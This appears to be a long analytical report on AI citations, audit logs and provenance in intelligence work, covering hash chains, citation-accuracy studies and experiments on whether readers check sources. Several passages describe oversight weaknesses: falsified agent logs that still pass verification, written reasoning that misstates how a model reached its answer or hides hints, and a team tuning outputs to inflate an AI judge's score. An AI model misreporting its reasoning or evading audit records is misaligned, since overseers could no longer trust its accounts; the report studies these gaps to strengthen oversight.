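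Whether faithfulness matters depends on the reader's purpose. A commander checking whether the warehouse stores rockets mainly needs a source that supports the claim, but an investigator asking why the system made the claim needs the source that influenced it. Faithfulness also matters when an agency withdraws a false report, because staff can find the statements that cite the report but may miss others that relied on it and cite something else.

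### What a link shows about the evidence

A working link shows where a statement might have come from. If the reader opens it and the source matches the statement, the reader also learns that someone once recorded this information. This is useful but leaves much of the intelligence question unanswered.

Suppose the system states that a warehouse stores rockets and links to an inspection report from 2019. The citation is accurate, but the rockets may have been moved years ago. The link also doesn't show whether the inspector was reliable, or whether other reports that agree all came from the same inspector, as happened with Curveball.

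Missing evidence is the hardest problem to spot. If the model received five chunks, a report saying the rockets had been removed may have ranked just below them. No link leads to that report, because nothing in the answer came from it. A reader could check every citation, find them all correct and still be misled. To find the report, the reader would need to run a new search for contrary evidence, which takes longer than opening a link.

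A linked source may also contain more than the model received. Palantir's *Retrieval context* explains that when a chatbot draws on database records, the platform passes their contents to the model as text and leaves out items it cannot print, such as references to images or videos. An analyst who opens the linked record might find a clear photograph there and assume the model had taken it into account.

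### How a tamper-evident log works

An operation log can fill some of these gaps. It can record which chunks the search returned and which the answer cited. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends tracking every version of the model, the prompts and the search index, along with approvals, exceptions and the reasons for them. With the old index, an investigator could repeat the search and see what ranked sixth. The paper also notes that organisations often scatter such details across configuration files, software tools and email threads. Sankar told the Senate much the same about military decisions.

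In a dispute, people also need to know that nobody has edited the log. The usual protection is a hash chain, an idea that *NovaFabric* (2026) traces to work on time-stamping by Haber and Stornetta. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, and even a small change to the text gives a different number. Each log entry stores a hash that depends on its own contents and on the hash before it:

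h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash of entry i, and h(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry. In a toy version that can be worked out by hand, a computer has already turned each entry into a number. The hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0. Later, somebody who wants to hide the age of the evidence changes "2019" to "2025" in the second entry, which changes that entry's number from 45 to 51.

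| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyst asks what the warehouse stores (12) | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. System retrieves a report from 2019 (45, later 51) | 12 × 7 + 45 = 129, so 29 | 12 × 7 + 51 = 135, so 35 |
| 3. Reviewer approves the assessment (30) | 29 × 7 + 30 = 233, so 33 | 35 × 7 + 30 = 275, so 75 |

If the culprit changes only the text, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 35 instead of the 29 in the log. If the culprit replaces 29 with 35, the third hash no longer matches. But if the culprit replaces the third hash too, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept the original final hash of 33 somewhere else can detect the change.

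Real systems use much stronger functions. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, uses SHA-256, which produces numbers up to 78 digits long. There is no publicly known practical way to find a different entry with the same hash. But the weakness in the last step of the example remains. The *aiAuthZ* paper acknowledges that someone with enough access could rewrite the entire log, and that only a copy of the latest hash held outside the system would reveal it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that when an organisation runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust it.

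Some civilian systems solve this by making the log public. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a protocol for logging the certificates that identify secure websites, so that anyone can audit the companies issuing them and the logs. An army cannot publish its targeting log, but it could deposit the latest hash each day with an inspector general or a court, since the hash does not reveal the entries. In *AIP security and privacy*, Palantir promises "auditing capabilities" and "historical lineage in AI operations", but gives no detail about tamper evidence or about who outside the operator could check the records.

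### Unaltered, complete and true

A hash chain protects a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them. A log with perfect integrity can still lack completeness, because relevant events are missing, and truth, because entries are incorrect.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give an invented example of a firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's log has a valid signature and an unbroken hash chain, and it lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway keeps its own records, which show four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that wasn't logged, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The hash chain cannot show which happened, because it protects only the entries in the log. Builders of such systems sometimes acknowledge this limit.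 *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, lists completeness as a "non-goal".

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the software that runs one AI coding agent so that it wrote false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. The researchers also examined 16 widely available systems for running agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

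Careful reading did not help much either. Dai and colleagues altered copies of genuine records and asked readers whether anyone had changed them. The best AI reader flagged about half of the altered copies, and a human panel flagged 37%. The researchers did far better by comparing the official record with their own independent ledger of the messages between the model and the software. In one set of tests, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

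This method for coding agents should also work for intelligence systems. A database of intelligence reports could keep its own list of every request the AI platform makes, and an inspector could compare that list with the platform's log. The company hosting the model could in principle keep another record, but according to Palantir's security page, outside companies hosting models for its platform do not retain prompts or answers. This is a sensible way to protect secret material, though it removes one possible check on the log.

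Records of approval also need careful checking. In another part of the email example, the agent's chat window records that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for it. The firm's policy requires that approval, so the firm's claim that a person approves every email is false. Zhao and colleagues add that even when all the records agree, they cannot show what the approver understood. A commander's logged approval of a strike likewise cannot show what the commander understood.

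### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can store this text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the text often differs from the process that produced the answer, even though it looks like the explanation an investigator most wants. The paper cites a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined rough estimates with remembered sums, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

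*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions with hints added to the prompts. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Across all the models, the reasoning acknowledged hints that attributed an answer to an expert only 53.9% of the time. An intelligence analyst might give the same kind of hint by writing, "Our senior imagery specialist thinks this is an armoured battalion. Do you agree?"

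Which text the log keeps also matters, because a log that saved only the models' final answers would lose most of the acknowledgements. A keyword count by Young found them in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only about 28.6% of the final answers.

Barez and colleagues note a criticism that hint tests can exaggerate the problem, and they still think written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring. An investigator can reasonably treat this reasoning like a witness's account of their own motives, which may provide leads but needs other evidence. The prompt and the retrieved chunks are firmer evidence, because an investigator can rerun the system without one of them and see whether the answer changes.

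### Tracing one statement with PROV

Anyone tracing a conclusion across several systems needs those systems to describe what happened in a common format. One option is PROV, which the web standards body W3C defines in *PROV-DM*.

Gil and Miles (2013), in *PROV Model Primer*, explain the three basic parts of a provenance record. Entities are things such as images, reports and datasets. Activities use entities and generate new ones. Agents are the people, organisations or software with some responsibility for an activity. In the primer's example, a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The blogger can use the provenance record to trace the chart back to the government data behind it, and to identify the man who compiled the chart and the company he worked for.

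The table applies the same scheme to an invented intelligence statement: "The warehouse probably stores rockets."

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the image | Satellite image | Imagery report describing six trucks | Imagery analyst |
| Summarising | Imagery report, intercepted phone call | AI summary | Language model, with its version number |
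| Drafting | AI summary | The statement about rockets | Second analyst, acting for an intelligence unit |

A reviewer would read the table from the bottom up. The second analyst drafted the statement from the AI summary, and the model produced that summary from the imagery report and the phone call. According to this record, the analyst used neither the image nor the call directly. The reviewer can then ask whether "probably" came from the analyst's own view of the evidence or from the summary. A plain link from the statement to the image would have hidden that the analyst worked from the summary.

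*Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for intelligence analysts, built on PROV with support from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In the paper's fictional demonstration, the transponder signal of a cargo ship, the *Lady Ada*, a shipping news report and a Twitter post all place the ship in the United States. The user can switch off any source or processing step and see whether the conclusion still holds.

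If the user distrusts what the ship reports about itself and excludes the transponder data, the other two lines of evidence still support the conclusion. But both rely on software that picks out names in text, so if the user excludes that software's output too, the conclusion has no support left. A list of source links would not have shown that these two seemingly independent lines shared a weak point.

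The tool also lets people add their own confidence ratings, using the scale in Directive 203, and see how doubt about one document affects the conclusions that depend on it. But the tool depends on every program logging its work correctly, completely and in enough detail. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the result could be misleading if one does not. They had also not yet tested whether the tool improved analysts' work.

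### From a link to a stopped error

Suppose an AI summary contains a false statement that a reader could detect by checking the evidence. A source link can stop the error only if the summary includes one that leads to the relevant evidence, and someone opens it, notices the mismatch and is able to act in time.

The chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each of the five steps, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and a real figure for the third step could come only from records of actual use.

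| Step | Illustrative chance | Errors remaining, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The statement has a link | 0.9 | 900 |
| The link leads to the relevant evidence | 0.8 | 720 |
| Someone opens it | 0.1 | 72 |
| They notice the mismatch | 0.7 | About 50 |
| They can act in time | 0.8 | About 40 |

Multiplying the five chances (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8) shows that about 4% of the errors are caught, so roughly 960 of the 1,000 get through. Perfect links, which would raise the first two chances to 1, would increase the share caught to only 5.6%. If readers opened 60% of the links instead of 10%, it would rise to about 24%. With these numbers, the third step, opening the link, has by far the most room for improvement.

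However, the steps affect one another. Readers who choose to open a link may already suspect something, which makes them more likely to spot an error. If a rule forces everyone to open 60% of links, many will only glance at the source. If the chance of noticing a mismatch then fell from 0.7 to 0.4, the total would be about 14%, which is still better than 4% but much less than the simple calculation gave.

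Even three readers who checked independently, each with the chances in the table, would together stop only about 11% of the errors. They can do nothing about a missing link, and in practice each may assume that another has checked.

### Barriers to opening a source or reading a log

Classification can reduce the third chance to zero for a particular reader. An analyst may be allowed to see an intercept when the commander who receives the summary is not, and an allied officer may not be allowed to know that the intercept exists. If readers would open 60% of links but are not allowed to open half of those, they open only 30%, and the total in the example falls to about 12%. Someone with the right clearance can check on the commander's behalf, but the commander then has to trust that person's judgment as well as the AI system.

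The system's designers can avoid dead links by searching only the documents that a given user may read. Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio* describes security controls of this general kind, which restrict what a language model can access. But restricting the search may leave the most important evidence out of the answer. If a secret report shows that the warehouse is empty, a user without access to it could receive a confident answer that omits the report, even though every link opens and every citation is correct. A notice that relevant material exists at a higher level would help, although sometimes the notice would give away a secret.

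A platform that links separate databases may hold a copy of a record from another agency's system, and the copy can go out of date when the original changes. PROV can describe the two as versions of the same thing, but someone still has to update the copy. Logs from different systems also need a shared reference number for each event. In the example of the AI email agent, one email lacks that number, and the firm lost the permission server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Nobody can then tell whether a person approved the email, and Zhao and colleagues argue that an auditor should say so, because a missing record does not prove there was no approval.

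Storing logs is expensive, which encourages organisations to delete them. A US government rule on computer security logs used to require 12 months of logs in active storage and another 18 in cheaper "cold" storage, according to *OMB M-26-14*, a blog post by the security company GuidePoint Security. Costs rose sharply, and some of the logs had little practical use. In 2026 the White House budget office replaced this with a risk-based rule. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that agencies must still store enough to investigate an attack and be able to combine logs from several systems. These rules concern network intrusions, and not all of the earlier requirements applied to the Defense Department, so they guarantee little about records of AI-assisted decisions.

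Some systems, such as *aiAuthZ*, erase the text of old entries but keep a hash of it and preserve the hash chain. An investigator could still prove that a decision took place and what the outcome was, but could no longer read what the model had received. If another office had kept a copy of the document, the investigator could compare its hash with the stored one to check whether the copy matched the erased text.

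Friedman and colleagues found that a full record of how one conclusion came about is often too large to assess as a whole, so their tool shows only the parts that depend on a chosen source or step. Zhao and colleagues recommend stating a precise claim before looking at any records. For example, "A human approves every target" becomes testable once it specifies which version of the approval rule applies, which strikes and dates it covers, which records would settle it and who keeps them. A single strike with no entry in a complete approval log would then disprove the claim. To confirm it, an inspector would also need a separate record of every strike, kept by someone other than the unit under review.

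## How often AI citations support what they are attached to

Researchers can measure the accuracy of source links without involving readers. They collect AI answers, open the cited sources and judge whether each source supports the statement attached to it. Published figures range from below 10% to above 90%, partly because the systems differ and the studies count different things.

### The early studies

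*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is an influential early audit of four search engines that write answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. In February and March 2023, the researchers gave each engine 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and 34 people judged the answers. A sentence counted as fully supported if a reader could accept it with the words "According to the cited web pages" in front.

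In the audit, citations fully supported an average of 51.5% of statements (citation recall), and an average of 74.5% of citations supported the statements they were attached to (citation precision). A statement with no citation lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. For example, if a four-sentence summary about a warehouse has two sentences with links that fully support them and two with no links, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. Recall is more useful to a commander because it includes statements with no citation to check.

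One engine generated the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet. The NASA page it cited reported only that Webb had confirmed its first exoplanet. The page was real and on the right subject, so a hurried reader could easily mistake it for support. Liu and colleagues also found that answers people rated more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. They suspected that engines that copied closely from web pages cited them accurately but answered the question less well.

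Liu's audit measured whether citations were supported, but not whether they were faithful. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) tested faithfulness in Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents. They used an earlier version of Khan and Bhuyan's test, adding a short phrase from an answer to another document and then asking the question again.

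When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited a randomly chosen document containing it 12% of the time. The rate rose to 57% when the altered document was relevant to the question but the model had not cited it before. The paper's summary describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful. That claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because the figure comes from one model and deliberately altered documents. Khan and Bhuyan's highest rate was far lower. There is still no good estimate of how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

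### Medical and news answers

SourceCheckup, a Stanford project, applied the same kind of audit to medicine. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes an early version in which researchers put 1,200 medical questions to five leading models. Software split the answers into single statements, and an AI judge compared them with their sources, covering over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The judge agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

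Most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, adds that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the models retrieved documents before answering.

In the largest audit of AI answers about news, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters working in 18 countries and 14 languages assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* describes the sourcing problems as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Gemini had them in 72% of its responses, while the other three assistants were each below 25%.

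These rates are per answer, so they look worse than rates per statement. If an answer contains ten statements and each has a 95% chance of being supported, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are supported. The 31% figure could therefore be consistent with fairly accurate individual citations.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell within a year, from 51% in the BBC's February 2025 study to 37%. The lower figure presumably covers a comparable subset of answers, since the rate across the whole later study was 45%.

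### Research agents that write long reports

A research agent searches many times, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Such a report is closer to an intelligence assessment than a chatbot's answer to a news question is.

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 AI models on 130 research questions. They checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the statement citing it. An AI model made the last two judgments, and the researchers calibrated its factual judgments by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand.

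For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were relevant. But the share of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but only 48% of its citations passed the fact check. A reviewer who only checks that each link opens a sensible page would find few problems.

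More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's fact-check score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. This is worrying for intelligence work, where searching more widely is usually a sign of diligence.

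The scoring method may make these results look somewhat worse than they are. The software assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have applied to only some of them. The software also checked each source separately, so a statement that needed two sources together could be scored as unsupported by either. Liu's team gave credit in such cases.

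In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where the errors arise. They ran three open-source research agents on 20 tasks and used an AI judge to measure citation recall. Nvidia's AI-Q scored 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 7.1%. People also labelled 50 sentences by hand to test the method that classifies the errors, and their verdicts matched the AI's on 76% of them.

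The three agents failed in different ways. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were claims that went beyond the material the system had gathered, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the source documents. TrajectoryKit repeatedly attached invented statistics to real sources. Invented statistics with real links are more dangerous than incomplete citations, which waste a checker's time but refer to evidence that exists. A reader who trusts the link has no reason to look further.

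When Hirsch and colleagues instructed the part of AI-Q that assembles the report not to use uncited information, recall on a larger set of 50 tasks rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. The standard errors were between 3 and 4 percentage points, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

Other tests give higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-level tasks, on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a test built from real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller's team took some of its questions from DeepResearch Bench, so the choice of questions cannot fully explain why its scores were lower.

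### Who judges the citations

Human judges are slower and more expensive than AI judges, but it is harder for designers to tune a system to suit them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trains assessors for its yearly Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). As Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, the assessors decide whether the first source cited for each sentence supports it fully, partially or not at all, and partial support counts as half. All the sources come from one fixed collection, as they would in many intelligence systems.

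*Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports that the NIST assessors gave one team's systems precision scores between 59% and 80%. In another part of the conference, an AI judge gave the team's systems 97% to 99% after the team had filtered their citations with a procedure similar to the judge's own. This showed, as the team had intended, that designers could exploit such a judge. A defence ministry should therefore ask who or what did the judging when a vendor offers a near-perfect score.

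| Study | Systems | Judge | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search engines, 2023 | People | Statements fully supported | 51.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same four | People | Citations that support their statement | 74.5% |
| EBU and BBC | Four assistants, 2025 | Journalists | Answers with a significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models | AI | Citations that pass a fact check | 39–77% |
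| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source agents | AI | Statements fully supported | 7–59% |
| *Insider Knowledge* | One team's systems | NIST assessors | Citations, with partial support as half | 59–80% |

Citations have probably improved since 2023, but these studies do not show by how much. In the closest comparison, AI-Q had a recall of 64.5% and a precision of 87.6% on the 50 tasks before any changes, while the early search engines averaged 51.5% and 74.5%. However, AI-Q answered harder questions, and an AI judged its citations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest models that Onweller's team tested, also have successors that may do better. The appearance of citations has clearly improved, since nearly all the links from the leading models now work.

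### Forty statements

Suppose an AI system drafts a brief with 40 statements, each with one citation. If 77% of citations support their statements, which is the best fact-check score in Onweller's study, the expected number of unsupported statements is about 9. At 94%, the best score on DeepResearch Bench, it is between 2 and 3.

Readers have to open the sources to find out which statements are unsupported. An unsupported statement may still be true, and some will concern trivial details. If each check takes three minutes (an invented but plausible figure), checking all 40 statements in the brief takes two hours. A reviewer with 15 minutes could check five statements chosen at random. If errors occur independently, the chance that all five are supported is p⁵, where p is the chance that any one statement is supported.

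| Support rate | Unsupported statements expected in 40 | Chance that five random checks find none | Average checking time per unsupported statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 21 | 3% | 6 minutes |
| 77% | 9 | 27% | 13 minutes |
| 94% | 2.4 | 73% | 50 minutes |
| 99% | 0.4 | 95% | 5 hours |

As citations become more accurate, each remaining error takes longer to find. A quick spot check would almost certainly reveal a problem in a brief whose citations were 48% accurate, but would usually find nothing at 94%. The reviewer might then reasonably pass a brief in which one of the two remaining errors was in the key judgment. More accurate citations are still worth having because fewer errors get through, but they may discourage people from checking, since checks find errors less often.

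Errors often cluster. If a model misreads one report and cites it in six places, a random check is more likely to miss all six errors, but a reviewer who finds one can then look for the others. Reviewers can also improve on random checks by starting with the statements that matter most to the decision.

### Tests on intelligence material

No one appears to have published measurements of how often citations in AI-written reports based on classified intelligence support the statements they are attached to. Agencies may have measured this in secret.

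The closest public study, by John Borek and Seth Marcotte with ODNI support, scored output from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against the tradecraft standards in Directive 203. They used ODNI's scale for evaluating analytic products and compared the output with the work of human analysts. According to a summary in the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models did best on clear argument, relevance and the analysis of alternatives. They had difficulty describing the quality and credibility of sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions and judgments.

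The models did well on the qualities that make a report persuasive but badly on those that help a reader decide how far to trust it, which is awkward for anyone relying on source links. However, the ratings measure how well a report describes its sources, not whether each citation supports its statement.

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question submitted by a US Air Force intelligence staff, asks how anyone could verify that a language model complies with Directive 203, including its requirement that readers can trace claims to sources. It does not offer an answer. The staff call the ability to summarise everything the agencies know about a topic "too powerful a tool to ignore", but they note that a model may invent sources and give different outputs for identical inputs, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did this.

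*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) tested related skills on datasets designed for intelligence analysis. The models summarised well but reasoned poorly about what the evidence meant. The paper also found that standard automatic scores, which compare the wording of two texts, were misleadingly high because reports in the same case share many names and themes. A similar problem could affect source links, since a report on the wrong warehouse may look much like a report on the right one.

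The University of Virginia's *Testing Time* assessed 13 models on data that change over time and found that they struggled to document how they reached their conclusions. The 2026 review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* concludes that most papers stop at drafting a report and do not test whether it would pass as verified intelligence.

### What carries over to classified reporting

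The errors models make when combining documents probably carry over to intelligence work, since agencies use the same kinds of model. In Hirsch's study, agent components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, while the AI-Q component that summarised several search results together made mistakes in 62%. An AI summary of one intercept may therefore deserve more trust than an AI assessment that draws on twenty reports, which is the kind of product an all-source analyst is supposed to write.

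Some problems should be smaller in a classified system, because its documents do not disappear behind paywalls and many follow a standard format. Onweller's study did not cover systems that search an organisation's internal files, so its figures could be too pessimistic for them.

But the tests above barely address the difficulties that intelligence sources raise. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. The tests deal mainly with the first two. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the source's reliability.

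Deception is the clearest example. If an adversary plants a forged order for a brigade to move north, and an AI system reports and cites it accurately, the citation passes every test of support. Web pages can be dishonest too, but few are written by a foreign intelligence service to mislead a particular reader.

An answer with accurate citations can also leave out conflicting reports, so a test would have to check whether it mentioned the evidence against its claims. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, a RAND Corporation benchmark by Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, leaves conflicts between sources for future work. A test would also have to check the age of the records, since an outdated record can still match the statement that cites it exactly.

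Images need a different kind of judge from text. The studies above checked text against text, and Hirsch's team even left out tables. Someone has to count the trucks to decide whether a satellite photograph supports "six trucks", and they need training to decide whether it supports "six military trucks". Two imagery analysts might disagree, and then the test has no agreed answer to score against.

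Hedged language is also easy to mishandle. If a source says only that a warehouse may hold rockets and the AI writes that it "probably" does, a judge looking mainly for matching facts could accept the claim as supported, even though Directive 203 gives "probably" a fixed range of likelihood. Assessors using NIST's grade of partial support might catch the difference, but only if they were told to look for it.

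An agency could measure much of this on its own documents. Cleared analysts could grade a random sample of statements from real AI-drafted briefs against their sources, without knowing which system wrote each one. With 400 statements and a true support rate of 77%, the estimate would usually fall within about four percentage points of the truth, though the error could be somewhat larger if errors cluster within briefs. An AI judge could extend the test more cheaply. Upadhyay and colleagues found that one ranked whole systems much as the NIST assessors did, although its scores varied more on individual questions. That may be good enough to choose between two vendors, but not to approve a particular brief.

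## Experiments on whether people check the sources they are given

Someone approving a brief has to compare its statements with their sources. Controlled experiments are a good way to find out what makes people do this, because researchers can plant errors, vary the links and record what participants open. But most participants have been students or members of the public answering questions that had no consequences for them.

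### Trust, opening and catching

Experiments on source links measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people trust an answer, whether they open its source, and whether they catch an error. A link might lead one staff officer to trust a claim that a warehouse holds rockets without opening the source. Another might open the linked report but skim it and miss that it describes a different warehouse. A third might reject the claim without opening the report, because the rockets would not fit in the building.

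Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, draw a similar distinction between scepticism, verification and reliance (whether an answer affects the user's decision). Nearly all of the 18 studies in their review measure reliance, but only six examine verification. When people relied less on wrong answers, researchers often inferred that those people had checked the answers, without observing them do so.

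### Trust rises when a link appears

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 303 people. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded it. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some groups were given citations to web pages that a search engine had matched to the answer, while others were given pages picked at random from other people's questions.

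Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The rise was small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one.

According to the paper's summary, even random citations raised trust, but the paper's figures support this only weakly. After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13. In a narrower comparison, answers whose random citations people had checked were trusted no more than answers without citations.

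Participants checked citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had them. This figure overstates how often they checked, because moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, but the experiment can't show whether checking reduced their trust or doubt made them check.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a similar effect on trust in a much larger experiment. They showed 4,927 American adults AI-written answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Participants who saw reference links rated the answers 0.09 points higher on a seven-point trust scale than those who saw the same text without links. They were also slightly more willing to share the answers. Replacing one of the references with a broken, irrelevant or invented one made no significant difference.

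These two experiments are the main evidence that links give people false reassurance. They show that the appearance of a link can raise trust, and that readers often fail to notice when a link is bad. But the researchers changed only the links, so neither experiment shows that links made people believe more false statements. A good-looking link under a false statement does more harm than a bad link under a true one. Li and Aral's test was also fairly mild, since the altered answers usually kept their other references.

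In Ding's experiment, people who checked the sources trusted the answers less, whereas Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI answers more clicked on sources more but spent less time on the answers. People may click because they doubt an answer or because they find it interesting, so a high click rate alone is poor evidence of careful checking.

### When links help people reject wrong answers

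The best evidence in favour of links comes from an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. An invented AI assistant called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to web pages, some with both and some with neither. The linked pages were real and relevant, and tended to be accurate.

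| What came with Theta's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided, which is probably why Theta's wrong answers were so convincing. Explanations made participants agree more with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points when there was no explanation and by 6 points when there was one. The 6-point reduction is more relevant to intelligence summaries, which normally give reasons.

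Participants opened at least one link for about a quarter of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. They were no more likely to open a link when Theta was wrong, which suggests that they couldn't tell which answers needed checking.

When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link, 24% if they ignored the links and about 20% if there were none. Opening a source seems to help, but participants chose when to click, and the more careful ones may account for part of the gap. Even after opening a relevant page, participants were wrong nearly two times in three.

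The links probably also helped some people who never opened them. Clicks were rare, so when links were available, people rejected about two-thirds of the wrong answers they caught without clicking. Some of these were surely lucky guesses. But 29 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources, so they treated a missing link as a warning. Military staff would lose that warning if their system attached a link to every statement, whether or not the source supported it.

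The same experiment partly supports the critics. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised participants' average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. More than two-thirds of those final answers were wrong. Links reduced the number of mistakes, but they may have made people more confident in the wrong answers they still gave.

People also caught some errors by reading carefully. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants answered correctly 30% of the time when the wrong explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.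 Still, a false summary is likely to be harder to catch when it is internally consistent.

### Bringing the source closer

Low opening rates are common when a source is on another website. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked on fewer than 25% of the references on every system. They engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. The small sample makes the study preliminary. Its participants had been told to assess accuracy, so the click rate may be much lower in everyday use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked on a source in about 1% of visits to Google's AI summaries.

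People opened sources at a very different rate when researchers put the evidence in the same window. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false. For each claim, participants could open two documents with a click, without leaving the page, and then had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

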